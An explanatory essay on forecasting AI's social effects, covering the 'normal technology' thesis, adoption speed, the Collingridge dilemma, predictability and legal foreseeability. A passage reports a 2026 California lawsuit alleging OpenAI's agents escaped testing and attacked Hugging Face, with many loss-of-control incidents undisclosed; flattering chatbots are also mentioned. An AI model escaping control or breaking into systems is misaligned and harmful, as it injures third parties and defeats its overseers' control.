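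A useful ability can go largely unused even when it costs users nothing extra. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reports that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to reasoning automatically. Someone who had followed only the models' test scores would not have expected such low use or its sudden rise.

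Rules can also matter more than ability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. How soon patients get a new drug therefore depends partly on whether regulators find faster ways to test it.

Rivals can cancel out a gain. If one side's lawyers write twice as many motions, the other side has to answer them, and both may end up working as long as before. Narayanan and Kapoor think this already happens in law and scientific research.

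Economists face a similar uncertainty even if they assume that everyone will adopt AI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI with three older inventions. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most people had one. The electric dynamo kept leading to further inventions, and the microscope made research more productive, so their effects on growth lasted longer. Generative AI could resemble any of the three, so the same adoption curve could lead to very different economies.

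### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, built a whole theory on the gap between ability and effect. By "normal", Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society. But they expect this to take decades, because a technology has to go through several stages:

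- **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
- **Innovation.** Companies turn the methods into products.
- **Adoption.** A person or organisation decides to use a product.
- **Diffusion.** Use spreads through the economy while organisations, habits and laws adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the others. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan used the electrification of factories as an example. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came once they had redesigned their factories around many small motors, which took decades. Prospect magazine mentions a more recent case, in which AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis in hospital patients often fail in real use.

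They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability in a day, but that doesn't show how many use it or for what. In one survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects, and they call the effects of the next three to five years "anyone's guess". In 2025 they wrote that AI companions and the harm done by flattering chatbots had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened.

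Someone could predict that the effects will be slow without foreseeing what they will be, if their pace depends on institutions, which change slowly whatever the technology. But some unforeseen uses may not require any institution to change.

### The evidence of 2026

The labour market has mostly behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, with no large effects on pay or total employment so far. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety, accepts their account of jobs, noting that American unemployment is below 5% and economic growth is about average. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues added that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Both this and OpenAI's mathematical results a month earlier fit their expectation that models will improve fastest where a computer can check the answer.

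Other changes have been much faster. British undergraduates began using AI for assessed work before universities had reorganised, and the number of disclosed software flaws rose sharply within a year. In both cases, individuals or small teams could act without waiting for an institution.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept part of this objection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they write that an attacker doesn't need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument that AI's effects will take decades therefore applies to productivity and jobs, while their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

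They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In 2026, models proved more persuasive than elite debaters in typed conversation. This makes the prediction somewhat less likely to hold but does not refute it, because changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act against their interests.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defends the theory "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. This condition is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a supporter could blame any sudden change on such a discontinuity.

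*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that the two are probably closer to right about the labour market of 2035. The LessWrong version of the essay objects when they conclude from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a fair objection to the inference, because a technology could spread as slowly as electricity and still change people's lives in a way that electricity never did.

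### Would agents need less reorganisation?

The comparison with factories assumes that people have to rearrange their work around the new technology, as factories did when electric motors replaced steam. Agents might instead fit into the way a firm already works. An agent can read the firm's existing email, fill in its forms and run its software, and a manager can give it instructions much as they would a new employee. It can also do some of the adapting itself, for example by writing the code that connects two old databases. If this works well, firms could skip much of the redesign that took factory owners decades.

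*Lab vs. Life* describes another way that AI could exceed the usual pace. Waymo's self-driving cars have taken 20 years to develop because each stage needed slow trials on real roads. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human after about three hours of training. Most office work falls between the two. An agent with strong general skills might need fewer trials in each new job, but a firm still learns about many mistakes only when a customer complains.

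Agents mainly reduce the effort of learning a new tool and fitting it into existing work. People still have to check the results, and this may take more work than before, since reviewing 50 actions by an agent takes longer than reading one answer. Somebody also has to decide whether the agent may spend money or see patients' records, and who is liable if it makes a mistake. So agents should spread fastest where mistakes do little harm and one person can give permission. The Danish records stop too early to test this, so the evidence against rapid change is weakest for agents, the systems that matter most now.

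### Easy to change or easy to understand

Governments would like to wait until the effects are clear, but by then the effects may be hard to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and other things depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time congestion and pollution were obvious, people had built cities around driving.

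Language models fit this description only partly, because companies can reverse some changes quickly. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users within days. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its parameters. Habits are also hard to reverse. Programmers who have stopped answering each other's questions online may not start again just because a company changes its chatbot.

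Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He recommended choosing options that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, and keeping alternatives available. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping enough staff who can do a task without a language model. Waiting can reduce flexibility, because people grow more dependent on the technology in the meantime. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal for AI policy under deep uncertainty, also warns that delay carries risks.

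### Predicting whether a system will succeed this time

To use a model safely, a hospital needs to know whether the model will be right about a particular patient, but it doesn't need to forecast the future of medicine. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that researchers should concentrate on such case-by-case questions and value predictability above performance.

One of its examples compares several self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does worse as roads become more winding, another does worse in fog, and others follow no simple pattern. Suppose the second system completes every trip in clear weather and fails in fog. A passenger who checks the forecast can use it safely on the 62.5% of days that are clear. A system that fails just as often but at random is unfit to use, because the passenger can't avoid its failures by choosing which days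 to travel.

The practical proposal is to build a second system that estimates a language model's chance of success before it starts a task. A company could then use the model only on documents it will probably handle correctly and give the rest to staff. This would also lower the cost of checking, which was a major factor in the firm's decision above.

The approach helps most when new cases resemble past ones. A predictor trained on ordinary requests may be no use against an attacker who looks for unusual ones. Uses that each succeed can also add up to a social harm. For example, a chatbot may reliably solve a student's homework while the student learns less. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* includes a user's growing dependence among the outcomes that researchers should try to predict, but dependence is much harder to measure than whether a car reached its destination.

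### What "foreseeable" means in court

People often disagree about whether an event was foreseeable because the word can apply to a kind of harm, such as a fire in a badly wired building, or to a particular event, such as a fire in the kitchen next Tuesday.

In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. If it was, a person who failed to take reasonable care may have to pay for it, even if nobody could have predicted exactly how it would happen. The Supreme Court of California applied this idea in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), after a car had hit a man in a telephone booth with a jammed door. The court let the case go to a jury. It was enough that the companies responsible for the booth could have foreseen a car hitting someone in a booth close to a busy road, even if they couldn't have foreseen that particular crash.

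The distinction explains an apparent contradiction in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes OpenAI's models as software that does "not behave predictably" and the attack as "entirely foreseeable". Both can be true because OpenAI could hardly have known which agents would attack which company or when, but it knew that the models were skilled at breaking into computers, and it had deliberately left out or removed safeguards for testing. The state also alleges that the test environment had exploitable flaws, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

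The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It doesn't rely on negligence, so the negligence rule is only a guide to how the word works. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the unfair competition law. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state still has to prove these allegations.

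OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may help to show that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but not that the harm was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every laboratory has identified.

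*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* suggests a demanding standard for liability, based on whether any available, diligent method could have predicted the harm, even if the designers didn't. Under that standard, companies become responsible for more harms as forecasting improves. However, some companies may issue fewer public warnings if they learn that these will count against them. California, for example, cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

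### Policies that need different amounts of foresight

Observers who disagree about prediction also recommend different policies. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues made five recommendations:

- Give academics more compute, so that people outside companies can study large models.
- Improve "red teaming", in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
- Experiment with new forms of oversight, such as outside bodies that can publicly criticise a company.
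- Build evaluation tools that search for unknown abilities as well as measuring known ones.
- Study why abilities sometimes jump, and whether any signs come first.

They argued that training a model like GPT-3 was affordable because it cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, while the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had cost $5 billion. Leading models now cost far more to train, which weakens this argument.

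Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which does not capture what reinforcement learning adds.

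Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against biological attacks whether or not the attackers used AI. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Because defenders could use them too, software became safer without governments restricting the tools.

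They object to relying on restrictions because these depend on a single chokepoint. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction that gains a few months does little unless defenders use the time. But they accept that testing models before release could be a modest way to give defenders that time. Jotwell adds that their case against drastic intervention doesn't extend to laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

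Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, which divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them, and repairing the damage. For AI-written scams, this could mean prosecuting the scammers, having banks delay suspicious payments, and refunding the victims.

The proposals differ in what somebody has to know beforehand:

| Proposal | What somebody has to know | If forecasts fail |
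|---|---|---|
| Red teaming and searches for unknown abilities (Ganguli and colleagues) | Very little, since the model already exists | Still useful |
| Research on jumps (Ganguli and colleagues) | Whether jumps have warning signs | Useful only if researchers find such signs |
| Limits on measured ability (Altman and Brockman) | Which score marks the start of danger | May come too late, or block a harmless model |
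| Resilience and adaptation (Kapoor and Narayanan, Bernardi and colleagues) | Which kinds of harm to prepare for | Still useful if people can recover from the harm |

Resilience is a sound approach because it requires only the looser sort of foresight that courts ask for. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can recover from an attack without having predicted who would carry it out, or with which model. But resilience is politically difficult. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many agencies to cooperate, which the American government does badly, while giving an order to a few companies is much simpler.

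Some harms are irreversible, however, and for those there is a better case for limiting models' abilities, even if the abilities are poorly measured. A large safety margin would make up for some of the uncertainty, but it would also delay models that would have been harmless. How large the margin should be depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is, which cannot be estimated from scaling laws or the history of electricity.
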